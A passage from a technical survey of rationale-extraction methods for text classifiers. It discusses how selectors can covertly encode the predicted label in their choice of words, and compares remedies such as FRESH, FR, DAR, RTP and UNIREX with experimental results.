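The following checks cover the problems above at a moderate cost. They assume a paragraph selector, but most of them apply to words too.

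1. Hide paragraphs before the network mixes them, to prevent the leak through the contextual vectors.

2. Compare selections of equal length. The supervised court model selected 33.1 per cent of paragraphs, with a spread of 6.0, against 31.7 per cent for sparsity alone. Taking each model's top *k* paragraphs, with the same *k* for every model, removes this difference.

3. Score random selections of the same length with the same model. If removing the rationale lowers the probability by 0.20 and removing random paragraphs lowers it by 0.12, the choice of paragraphs accounts for only 0.08. Chalkidis and colleagues give a random baseline for agreement with the expert but none for the faithfulness scores, so it is unclear how much of the singularity model's 0.204 would follow from removing any 30 per cent of a case.

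4. Score every model's selections with one common evaluator, trained on random shares of the text from none to all, so that no model benefits from its own practice. The evaluator measures how much evidence a selection contains, so the model's own scores from the previous step are still necessary to test what that model used.

5. Train a new predictor on the complements and another on what random selections of the same length leave behind. If the first does about as well as the second, the rationale has removed no more evidence than chance would. The new predictor must not be able to tell which paragraphs are missing, or it may learn a code. The court's paragraphs begin with their numbers, so an evaluator should delete these first.

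6. Repeat the training with several seeds, and report the spread of every score. With singularity, F1 from the complement was 2.9 points lower than with sparsity alone. Over five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the result is borderline. Twenty runs each would halve the error.

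## When the selector decides and the rationale only passes on the verdict

Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example in which a model reads the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" and predicts that it is negative, with the word "disappointed" as its rationale. The prediction is wrong, but the rationale makes the mistake look understandable. In the example's training data, however, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is, because many reviewers write that they were not disappointed. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then selects "disappointed" because that word will make the predictor output "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have classified the review as positive.

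The rationale is short and continuous, and the predictor did use it, but the reason for the decision is in the selector, where the reader can't see it.

This can happen because the predictor learns what a word means only from the reviews in which the selector picks it. Suppose half of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, so the word alone is uninformative. If the selector picks it only after classifying a review as negative, and is right nine times out of ten, then 90 per cent of the reviews from which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative. The predictor correctly learns to answer "negative" with 90 per cent confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The model predicts, selects and predicts again, instead of selecting first and then predicting.

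Degeneration, in which the selection is a code such as a comma, is a cruder version of the same failure, and a reader may notice it. A dominant selector, though, can pick text that looks right. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe how to build one on purpose. An ordinary classifier is first trained on full texts. If it predicts "positive", the three most positive words are selected, and if "negative", the three most negative. A predictor is trained on those words, and then a single network is trained to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together. The result looks like any other rationale extractor, but a black box that reads the whole text makes every decision. Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary joint training can produce the same kind of model unintentionally.

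A sparsity penalty can even encourage the selector to encode the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when the labels contain no noise and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector can do this by selecting at most one feature per example. If the penalty rises with every selected feature, such a code is the preferred solution. The court model also has more than enough possible selections for a code, since there are 821 ways to allege at most two of the 40 articles and more than a million ways to select eight of 25 paragraphs.

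### Evidence that selectors do this

Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decisions from its masks alone, without the words. On long film reviews, it correctly predicted 69.1 per cent of the 2016 design's decisions, against 50 per cent for random guessing. On news stories with four possible topics, it correctly predicted 41.4 per cent of that design's decisions and 42.4 per cent of HardKuma's, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They also predicted the decisions from the length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For the 2016 design on film reviews, these predictions were correct 57.8 per cent of the time, against 51.2 per cent using the same measurements from the full review.

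These results show that the masks contain information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. The masks could also contain this information without the selector encoding a verdict in them. If critics who dislike a film tend to give their verdict at the end, a selector that only picks out evidence will select later words in negative reviews.

In a master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) reports a more direct test on FEVER, where a model reads a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. Nobody can do this without the claim. Holvoet trained a word-level version of Paranjape and colleagues' sentence-level design, adding a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The table gives validation accuracy for the best run of each kind. The last column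 shows how well a classifier trained separately on full texts did with the same rationales.

| | Claim words selected (%) | Accuracy (%) | Separate classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, full text | | 93 | |
| Classifier, document without the claim | | 53 | |
| Extractor, 10% of the text | 90 | 87 | 84 |
| Extractor, 20% of the text | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| Extractor with the penalty, 10% | 0 | 82 | 49 |
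| Extractor with the penalty, 20% | 0 | 82 | 49 |

With the penalty, the predictor receives only words from the document, which are almost useless without the claim, yet it is right 82 per cent of the time. The selector must have compared the claim with the document and passed on the result through its choice of words. In one case, the model correctly predicted "supports" from a rationale made up almost entirely of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", repeated several times. Holvoet looked for the code linking the choice of words to the verdict but could not find it.

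The separate classifier's 49 per cent is weaker evidence because it may be partly due to the text fragments being unfamiliar to the classifier. The comparison with 53 per cent does not have this problem.

The penalty forced the model into this behaviour, but some models learned it without the penalty. Across training runs that differed only in their random seed, the selector picked between 2 and 94 per cent of the claim. In some runs it picked only 2 to 4 per cent, and test accuracy still reached 75 to 77 per cent. The experiment covers one architecture, and the models were not accurate enough on a second dataset, of reading-comprehension questions, to give a clear result.

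Holvoet also tested a remedy, a loss that penalises the squared difference between the outputs of the predictor and the fixed, separate classifier on the same rationale. This reduced the average accuracy gap between the two from 21 to 8 points when the model selected 10 per cent of the text, and from 11 to 3 points at 20 per cent. The fixed classifier never learned the code, so the loss penalises the model for using one. But it would not penalise the selector in the Iran example if an ordinary classifier also treats "disappointed" as negative.

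### Changing one word

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale is an explanation only if people can understand how the selector chose it. They ask which part of the model is interpretable if the selector is a black box like the predictor. They compare the rationale to the vector that an image classifier passes to its last layer. That vector also condenses the input, but few people would call it an explanation.

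To find out how well people can understand a selector, Zheng and colleagues trained the 2016 design and HardKuma on single sentences from film reviews, with five sentiment classes. Both models selected about a quarter of the words. The researchers then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, such as "slice" for "piece". They used BERT to generate 30 replacements that fitted the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to filter out those that changed the meaning. When people checked 100 replacements, they found that 91 preserved the sentiment and that the original rationale would still have been adequate in all 91.

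When replacing a word left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in 33.5 per cent of cases for HardKuma and 22.6 per cent for the 2016 design. For HardKuma, over 70 per cent of the changes were to words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away from it.

In a small user study, graduate students with a background in machine learning looked at ten examples of a model's selections. They then saw pairs of sentences that differed by one synonym and were asked to match each selection to its sentence. They matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, where guessing would give about 40.

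These experiments show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they make the decision. When two words are almost equally useful, a selector may switch between them after any small change. Most of the changes involved only one word, and HardKuma, the more accurate of the two models, classified just 47.3 per cent of the sentences correctly. Unstable selections are still a problem for users, who can't tell why the model highlighted one word and not another.

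### What defenders of the design can answer

One answer is that the predictor saw only the rationale, so nothing else can have affected the prediction. In a strict design this is true as long as the mask stays fixed. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the mask, and so changes the prediction. The guarantee covers the predictor and not the model as a whole. (The court model lacks even the narrower guarantee, because hidden paragraphs can affect the vectors of selected ones.)

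A builder can test the whole model by rewriting a paragraph outside the rationale and letting the selector choose again. Suppose the prediction flips, although the paragraphs in the original rationale are still in the text. If the new rationale includes the rewritten paragraph, the reader can at least see what changed the decision. Otherwise, text that the reader never sees affected the outcome.

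Defenders can also point out that the complement adversary, the second predictor that looks for evidence outside the rationale, does more than remove crude codes. In the Iran example, "Iran" stays in the complement, so the adversary would confidently predict "negative" and the penalty would push the selector to include the word in the rationale, where the reader would see it.

But a rationale that contains all the real evidence passes the adversary's test even if it also contains a code, like the comma described earlier, and the predictor uses only that code. Zheng and colleagues add that the extra evidence makes the problem harder to notice because the rationale looks more reasonable.

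The most promising answer is that a selector without access to the labels can't, in principle, pass on a verdict, but few selectors qualify. In joint training, the selector doesn't receive the label as an input, but the loss that trains it depends on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the selector would have to be a true summariser with no access to the task, and that no model at the time was one. FRESH, Jain and colleagues' method, trains its two parts separately, but its selections come from a classifier that has learned the labels. In the mask test on film reviews, the guessing network was right 54.2 per cent of the time for FRESH, much closer to chance than for the 2016 design. On news topics it was still right 35.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent.

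A task-agnostic selector may also leave out text that is relevant to the task. A good general summary of a prison case might omit the one sentence about guards opening the applicant's letters, which is the evidence for an allegation under Article 8, the right to respect for private life.

### Predicting first and checking the selection afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the hidden first prediction explicit, in a scheme they call predict-select-verify:

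1. The predictor makes its decision from the full text.
2. The selector picks a passage as evidence for that decision.
3. The predictor reads the passage alone, and the passage counts as evidence only if the decision is the same.

Because the decision comes first, the selector can't influence it, and hiding text doesn't reduce accuracy. The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The passage is guaranteed to be enough for the predictor to reach the same decision, but it isn't guaranteed to contain everything the decision depended on. If ten paragraphs of a court case report extensions of the same detention, any one of them might pass the check, regardless of which ones mattered to the original prediction.

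A rationale can also pass the check and tell the user almost nothing. For example, the word "nice" from a long, mixed product review would probably lead the predictor to "positive". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a comparison in which the user picks a class that the model did not predict and a passage that seems to support it. If the predictor assigns that class to the passage alone, the program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction.

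They also automate the choice of passage, and give the example of a news story about a fault in Siemens phones. The model classified the story as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, it classified the story correctly. Adding back any one of three words from the headline, "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users", brought the error back, which shows a developer that a single headline word is enough to cause it.

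Zheng and colleagues instead want the rationale to come before the decision. They object that checking a passage means running the model on texts with missing words, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this objection by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts, much as Madsen and colleagues did later. Which order is better depends on what the user needs. A lawyer who wants some support for an allegation can use a verified passage, but an auditor who wants to know everything that influenced the prediction can't rely on it.

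### Real evidence of the wrong thing

Even a selector that does not use the rationale to pass on its own verdict can choose text that predicts the label without being a reason for it. For example, the models of Chalkidis and colleagues selected references to medical examinations as support for Article 3. People who allege ill-treatment have often seen a doctor, so such a reference helps predict the allegation.

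Sparsity and continuity can't penalise this, because they depend only on the positions of the selected paragraphs. Comprehensiveness and singularity depend on predictions, but they reward any text that predicts the label. Comprehensiveness can even make the problem worse. Suppose the rationale gives Article 3 a probability of 0.8, and the complement gives it 0.7 because it contains a routine prison medical examination. With a margin of 0.3, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.17. If the selector moves the examination into the rationale and the complement's probability falls to 0.2, the loss drops to zero.

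*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate the reasons for a rating from text that is only correlated with it. Its example is a beer review with a positive rating for smell. The sentence about smell is the reason for the rating. The overall verdict also predicts the rating, because a good smell improves the verdict. The sentence about palate predicts it too, because beers that smell good often taste good. In the paper's simplified model, each of the three predicts the rating correctly 90 per cent of the time, so a selector can't identify the reason from predictive power alone.

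One solution requires data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. Suppose 60 per cent of one brand's reviews praise the smell, compared with 50 per cent of another's. In both brands, 90 per cent of the reviews that praise the smell have a positive smell rating. But among reviews with a favourable overall verdict, the share with a positive smell rating is 92.6 per cent for the first brand and 90 per cent for the second. The selector should therefore prefer text whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

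To enforce this, they train two predictors on the rationale, and only one of them also receives the environment. If $L_i$ is the loss of the predictor without this information and $L_e$ the loss of the one with it, the selector minimises

$$L_i + \lambda \max(L_i - L_e,\; 0).$$

If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the rationale contains something whose meaning varies between environments, and the selector incurs a penalty.

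The signal can be very weak. In the beer example, when the rationale consists of the overall verdict, the better-informed predictor's cross-entropy is only about 0.001 lower, so training could easily miss the difference. The environments have to differ much more than they do in this example for the method to work well.

In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues added commas and full stops to film reviews so that the punctuation matched the sentiment 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 70 per cent in the other. This makes the advantage about 0.03, roughly thirty times larger. In the test data, the punctuation mostly matched the opposite sentiment. The 2016 design selected it in 78.2 per cent of test reviews and reached 72.3 per cent accuracy. The invariant version never selected it and reached 87.1 per cent. Chang and colleagues left out the three-player model because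 it would obviously fail. Its selector has to take all the punctuation to leave no clue for the complement predictor.

The beer reviews used for training were deliberately chosen to have the most similar ratings across aspects. The table gives F1 scores for 20-word rationales, measured against the text that humans marked.

| | 2016 design | Three players | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
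| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

On appearance, the three-player model was slightly more accurate than the invariant model on the validation reviews (82.6 per cent against 81.3), although it rarely selected the right text. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) also found that the 2016 design was vulnerable, as it always selected the punctuation added to beer reviews.

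In both experiments, Chang and colleagues chose their settings on validation data in which the misleading correlation was absent or much weaker. A builder who doesn't know about the correlation can't prepare such data. The invariant method can still fail. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), a thesis that proposes a rival method, shows a beer review for which the invariant method selected the wrong text for both palate and taste.

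For court cases, the defendant states could serve as environments. This would help if medical examinations predict Article 3 allegations much better in some states than in others. If the relation is about equally strong everywhere, the method is unlikely to remove it.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a misleading correlation even if the data contain none. Almost every beer review has a full stop, so full stops don't predict the rating. But suppose that early in training the selector happens to select a full stop in 60 per cent of positive reviews and 40 per cent of negative ones. If the classes are equally common, 60 per cent of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews, so the predictor starts to treat them as a sign of a positive rating. The selector can then lower the loss by selecting full stops more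 often in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

Treating the selected text as a fair sample is a mistake, because the predictor learns $P(Y \mid Z, g)$, the probability of the label given the rationale and this particular selector, rather than $P(Y \mid Z)$. To strengthen the pattern, the selector has to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so this is another way the selector can end up deciding the label.

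In a supporting experiment, a selector trained only to meet the length and continuity constraints picked about 10 per cent of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews for aroma. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same selections, which suggests that they contained little real evidence.

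This experiment doesn't quite support its intended conclusion, because the selector never used the labels and so had no systematic way to make its choices match them. The predictor also did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training set. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit almost any selection, so we can learn little about the rationales from high training accuracy.

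Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that picks text to make the predictor give the wrong answer. The predictor learns to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker picks. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. Real praise is harder to exploit this way because negative reviews contain less of it.

A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose the selector picks a certain piece of text in a share $a$ of positive reviews, and the attacker picks it in a share $b$ of negative ones. With equally common classes and equal weights, the predictor's best estimate that the review is positive is the average of its targets:

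$$\frac{a \cdot 1 + b \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b}.$$

A full stop is available in every review, so $a$ and $b$ can both be 1, and the estimate is 0.75. For praise that appears in every positive review but only a fifth of negative ones, the estimate is 0.92. The code still partly works, but real evidence now gives a lower loss. The formula also shows why mixed reviews do little harm. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate can't fall below 0.75 as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

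They tested the attacker on three aspects of beer reviews at three rationale lengths, and on three aspects of hotel reviews at one length. F1 against human-marked text improved in all twelve comparisons with the 2016 design, by 0.9 to 9.0 points for beer and 4.6 to 13.6 points for hotels. The largest gain was on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy there fell from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent. The attacker also improved a stronger model that shares one encoder between selector and predictor. Attackers usually reversed the prediction when the model lacked the 50/50 training, but only about half the time when it had it.

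Each text result comes from a single random seed, which is a weakness because other designs have varied greatly between seeds. Improvement in all twelve cases is unlikely to be luck, but the size of any one gain is uncertain. On two graph datasets, where the results are averages of five runs, the gains over the 2016 design were 3.6 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points.

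The attacker should also help against some dominant selectors. If "disappointed" is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the attacker can pick it from positive reviews, making the predictor less confident in predictions based on it. The attacker would help much less with medical examinations in court cases. These are already correlated with Article 3 allegations in the data, so the attacker would find few of them in cases without such an allegation, and the predictor would continue to treat them as evidence of one.

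## Changing the training scheme instead of adding penalties

Adding penalties or an attacker does not change the basic training loop of the 2016 design, in which the selector and the predictor learn from each other from the start. Learning this way can trap both at a poor selection, a problem that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls interlocking.

Suppose a model has to predict a beer's aroma rating, and early in training the selector mostly picks sentences about colour. The predictor reaches a loss of 0.50 on these sentences. It has seen very few sentences about aroma, so its loss on those is 0.69, no better than guessing. With more training on them, it could reach 0.20. But the selector currently gets a lower loss from colour, so it keeps picking colour. Sparsity and continuity penalties don't help, because they don't depend on the content of the selected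 text.

### Training the parts separately

FRESH, from Jain and colleagues, avoids interlocking by fixing the selections before the predictor starts to learn:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score each word by that classifier's attention weights or gradients, and keep a fixed share of the text, either the highest-scoring words or the best unbroken span.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone, and use it for the final predictions.

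The scores don't have to explain the original classifier faithfully, because a separate classifier that reads only the kept text makes the final prediction. Keeping a fixed share of the text replaces the sparsity penalty, and choosing a span replaces the continuity penalty, but there is no replacement for the comprehensiveness or singularity penalties.

The table gives the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) when every method keeps its highest-scoring words, which make up between 10 and 30 per cent of the text. All the methods use BERT or a closely related model.

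| Macro F1 (%) | Full text | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH, gradients | FRESH, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 90 | 74 | 59 | 68 | 81 |
| News topics | 94 | 92 | 72 | 86 | 91 |
| Evidence Inference | 73 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 66 |
| Film reviews | 95 | 87 | – | 93 | 94 |
| MultiRC | 68 | 64 | 44 | 66 | 63 |

With attention scores, FRESH clearly beats the 2016 design on three datasets and trails it by a point on the other two. Part of its advantage is that its scores vary less between runs. On film-review sentences, the 2016 design scored between 47 and 84 over five random seeds, while FRESH scored between 80 and 82. The 2016 design's best run beat every FRESH run, but users can't count on getting such a run. The 2016 design also needed a new search for its penalty weights whenever the target length changed, while FRESH has no such weights.

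The choice of scoring method matters a lot. Attention and gradients differ by 13 points on film-review sentences, so it is worth comparing several methods on development data.

FRESH can also learn from human-marked words if the builder trains a separate selector. This helped slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. The same marks helped the 2016 design considerably on Evidence Inference, probably because it had more to gain. (On the court cases, training on silver labels did not help either.)

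The drawback of separate training is that the selector gets no feedback from the final classifier. If step 2 leaves out a useful sentence, training the classifier cannot correct the omission. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't explain why it selected a passage. The test that predicted decisions from masks also suggested that the selection can still encode the decision.

### Sharing one encoder

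In *FR* (folded rationalization), Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) keep joint training but give the selector and the predictor the same encoder. They had noticed that the 2016 design agreed best with human marks when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A predictor that learns too fast comes to rely on whatever the selector happens to pick early on. Sharing the encoder links the two learning speeds without tuning.

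In FR, the encoder reads the full text, and a small layer turns each word's vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then reads only the selected words, and another small layer makes the prediction. As in any strict design, hidden words cannot directly affect the prediction. But because the encoder has also learned from full texts, it is more familiar with evidence that the selector has been leaving out. FR keeps only a length target and the switch penalty.

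To test for interlocking, Liu and colleagues used a deliberately bad start. They first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole model to predict another aspect. After 20 rounds of this, the F1 against human-marked words for palate was 0.6 for the 2016 design and 52.9 for FR. (The figure for the older design comes from the 2021 paper on interlocking.)

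In another test, the selector was first trained to pick the first word of a review for one label and skip it for the other, so that its choice revealed the label. When this code was about 75 per cent accurate at the start of joint training, the 2016 design ended with an F1 of 8.8 and an accuracy of 87.6 per cent for palate, while FR had an F1 of 51.0 and an accuracy of 84.8 per cent. The 2016 design kept the code and predicted well with it, but FR largely unlearned it. FR's F1 was still 16 points lower than after a normal start, so sharing an encoder protects only partly against this problem.

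Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a perfectly trained FR predictor gives the same output for every rationale that contains no evidence. One step of the proof is invalid, so the case for FR depends on the experiments. They infer from an unchanged selection that the encoder's vectors are also unchanged, but the selection layer reduces each vector to a single probability, and many different vectors give the same probability.

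Those experiments used small recurrent networks. When Jiang and colleagues shared a BERT encoder in much the same way, agreement with human-annotated rationales collapsed, so FR's gains may not carry over to large pretrained networks.

### Checking the rationale with a frozen classifier

A builder can instead bring in a judge that never learned from the selector, as Holvoet did with a fixed classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, train a classifier on full texts, freeze it, and then let it read the rationales as well. Their method, DAR, has the objective

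$$L = L_p + L_t + L_{\text{sparsity}} + L_{\text{continuity}},$$

where $L_p$ is the predictor's loss on the rationale and $L_t$ is the frozen classifier's loss on the same rationale. Only the selector can lower $L_t$.

One negative review says of the aroma that "stale cereal grains dominate", but the 2016 design selected only a dash and still predicted the label correctly. Suppose the predictor's loss is 0.05 with the dash, because it has learned to treat the dash as a code for the label, and 0.20 with the phrase. Training on this loss alone favours the dash. A classifier trained on full reviews can't infer the label from a dash, so its loss might be 0.69 with the dash and 0.25 with the phrase. Adding the two losses gives 0.74 for the dash and 0.45 for the phrase, so training on the sum favours the phrase.

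The motivation was a test of the 2016 design. Liu and colleagues gave its predictor full hotel reviews instead of rationales. The predictor had classified well from rationales, but with full reviews it recognised only 1 per cent of the positive reviews on service and labelled every review negative on cleanliness. They conclude that it had learned something other than what the words mean. Unfamiliar input may explain part of the failure, since the predictor had been trained on only about a tenth of each review. However, DAR's predictor had not been trained on full reviews either, and it classified them well in most cases.

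The table gives F1 against human-marked words, for selections of similar length. The figures for the 2016 design come from the paper on FR.

| F1 (%) | 2016 design | FR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.1 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 38.7 | 39.5 |

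Both methods improve on the 2016 design for every aspect, usually by much more than singularity's 1.7 points on the court cases, though the measures and tasks differ. FR and DAR perform about equally well. The DAR paper reports a lead of 8.6 points over the best rival on palate, but its comparison omits FR, which the same group had published a year earlier and which had scored slightly higher than DAR on that aspect. DAR is more accurate on hotels, with 97.0 per cent for location and 97.5 for service, against 93.5 and 94.5 for FR, but it has to train and store an extra network.

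With BERT on beer appearance, DAR raised F1 from 20.5 for the 2016 design to 72.8, while accuracy fell from 92.1 to 89.9 per cent. Much of the 52-point F1 gap probably arose because the baseline trained badly. A plain BERT extractor can evidently work, since Jiang and colleagues' strict model with two BERTs scored 82.8 on the same aspect.

If the frozen classifier relies on a shortcut, training rewards the selector for choosing that shortcut. The classifier was also trained on whole texts but has to score fragments, so some of its feedback may be arbitrary.

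### Asking what the rest of the text would add

The methods so far still look for text that predicts the label. The usual objective is to choose the rationale $R$ that has the highest mutual information with the label $Y$, which means it removes the most uncertainty about $Y$. This objective is called maximum mutual information, the "MMI" in the title *Breaking Free from MMI*. An alternative is to require that the complement $R^c$ adds no information about the label once the rationale is known. This condition is called d-separation when it follows from a causal diagram.

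The two objectives are closely related. The information in the full text $X$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;R^c \mid R).$$

The data fix the left-hand side, so raising the first part on the right lowers the second by the same amount. With perfect predictors, both objectives would lead to the same rationale. They can still behave differently in training, because the second part can be estimated separately. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities given the full text and those given the rationale. If the full text gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 and the rationale gives 0.60, the divergence is 0.23. If the rationale gives 0.85, the divergence is 0.01.

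Two earlier designs that the paper on FR describes compare predictions in a similar way. DMR matches the predictor's output to that of a classifier trained on full texts. A2R, from the paper on interlocking, matches it to the output of a predictor that reads all the words with soft weights. In the paper on FR, DMR's F1 is 2 to 10 points higher than the 2016 design's on all three hotel aspects but 13.5 points lower on beer palate. A2R's results are also mixed. DMR makes several other changes, so its scores don't isolate the effect of matching predictions.

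This objective differs from comprehensiveness. When a case repeats its evidence, one paragraph may make the others redundant. The condition is then met, even though the complement predicts the allegation as well as the rationale does.

The objective also doesn't remove every misleading clue. In the beer example from *Invariant Rationalization*, 90 per cent of reviews that praise the smell have a positive smell rating. If the reviewer's overall verdict is also favourable, the share rises to 98.8 per cent, assuming that the verdict reflects the smell rating and matches it nine times out of ten. The objective therefore favours selecting the verdict as well, because it adds information. It would exclude a remark about palate if that remark were related to the smell rating only through the smell.

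### Learning from a larger extractor

Small networks have particular trouble with joint training because the selector and predictor both start out weak. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) presents REKD, a method that trains a large extractor first and uses it to teach a small one. The student still trains on the labels, with a penalty on the squared difference between the rationale's length and a target length, but it also learns to match the teacher's selection probability for each word and the teacher's final prediction. REKD drops the continuity, comprehensiveness and singularity penalties.

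The student learns to match the teacher's selection probabilities. At first, a temperature of 5 smooths both sets of probabilities, so the student learns roughly which words matter. The temperature falls to 0.1 during training, which makes the targets almost binary.

On IMDB film reviews, with about 10 per cent of the words selected and ten runs per model, the results were:

| Accuracy (%) | Full text | Extractor alone | Extractor with a teacher |
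|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

The teacher, a larger BERT, averaged 91.2 per cent. Both students beat classifiers of their own size that read the entire review, but this doesn't show that reading less text is better, because only the students learned from a teacher. A fair comparison would also train the full-text classifiers to match a teacher's predictions.

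Dai and Goebel used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, to test which part of the teaching matters. The model selects squares of each image. Their smallest model reached 79.7 per cent without a teacher and 93.6 with the full method. Learning only the teacher's selections gave 93.0, while learning only its predictions gave 65, worse than having no teacher. When the student learned from an extractor of its own size, it reached only about 82 per cent. The gain therefore comes mainly from learning a strong teacher's selections.

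These experiments measure only accuracy. Dai and Goebel defend this by noting that scoring rationales on agreement with people can penalise a model whose rationales faithfully show a shortcut, such as predicting cancer from a hospital's name. But accuracy doesn't distinguish a faithful rationale from a code either. Dai and Goebel argue that a teacher limits the student's ability to develop its own code. The student could still copy a code from the teacher, so a builder has to check the teacher first.

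### Explaining a decision made from the full text

Brinner and Zarrieß's rationalized transformer predictor (RTP) classifies the full text instead of the rationale alone, and produces a mask for each class in the same pass. For each correct class, training then creates two altered versions of the text, one with everything outside the mask faded out and one with everything inside it faded out. The same network classifies both, and training favours masks for which it predicts the class from the rationale but gives it a low probability from the complement.

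The network learns only to produce better masks, not to classify these altered texts, so encoding the label in the mask brings no benefit and interlocking cannot develop. RTP keeps sparsity, MaRC's form of continuity and a comprehensiveness loss. Because the masks change smoothly, training needs no random sampling.

On film reviews, classification F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.955 for the three-player design and 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. The comprehensiveness score was 0.851 and word agreement with people was 0.544, compared with 0.354 and 0.465 for the three-player design. On the invasion biology abstracts, the comprehensiveness score rose from 0.472 to 0.697 and word agreement from 0.286 to 0.416, but the sufficiency score, where lower is better, rose from 0.017 to 0.088.

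Some of RTP's gain in comprehensiveness is expected, because its training loss targets nearly what the score measures. The masks and the classifier also share an encoder, so training the masks can still change the classifier. RTP's better agreement with human annotations is more informative, because training used none of them. But on the dataset of abstracts, RTP has an advantage because some abstracts belong to several classes and the older designs produce only one mask for all classes.

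As in predict-select-verify, the classifier keeps its accuracy, but any word in the text may have influenced the decision.

### Training directly on the scores

*UNIREX* (2021) goes furthest in this direction by turning the evaluation scores into training losses. A task model predicts from the full text, and an extractor scores each word. Training adds three losses to the usual one. A comprehensiveness loss applies unless removing the top-scoring words makes the prediction enough worse, and a sufficiency loss applies unless those words alone predict the label well enough. The third loss compares the extractor's scores with words that people marked. The method fixes the share of words to keep and has no continuity penalty.

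Picking the top words blocks the gradient, so the faithfulness losses can train only the task model, not a separate extractor. The extractor learns to pick the words people would pick, and the task model learns to depend on those words.

One ablation applies the faithfulness losses but chooses words with fixed rules instead of a trained extractor.

| Words used in training | Comprehensiveness score | Sufficiency score | Accuracy (%) |
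|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.05 |
| Marked by people | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.81 |
| Inverse of the human marks | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 92.97 |

The words that people left unmarked get about the same comprehensiveness score as the words they marked, though sufficiency does distinguish the two selections. The task model can evidently learn to lose confidence when almost any chosen set of words disappears, with little effect on accuracy. It may have come to rely on those words, so the score could still be accurate. It may also have learned to react to the gaps, as the rigged classifier of Hsia and colleagues did. Either way, the higher score comes from changing the model and doesn't show that the method is better at finding what a model uses.

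*UNIREX* reports an average lead of 32.9 per cent over the strongest baselines on normalised relative gain, a combined measure of faithfulness, agreement with people and task performance. This measure rescales each score so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages over the three parts. If three methods had accuracies of 93.0, 93.5 and 94.0 per cent, their rescaled scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1. Tiny differences can therefore look large, and adding or removing a method can change the other methods' scores. Two of the three parts also measure what *UNIREX* was trained to improve. In the user study, which avoids this problem, people judged the rationales from *UNIREX* more plausible than those from other methods.

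Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, use the same losses but let the faithfulness losses reach the extractor as well. They estimate the missing gradient by changing the word scores slightly and observing how the selection changes. The extractor can then look for words that matter to the task model, so the task model no longer has to do all the adapting. One of their comparisons gives these rescaled scores:

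| Method and added training | Faithfulness | Agreement with people | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UNIREX*, shared encoder, both | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| *REFER*, human marks only | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| *REFER*, faithfulness only | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| *REFER*, both | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

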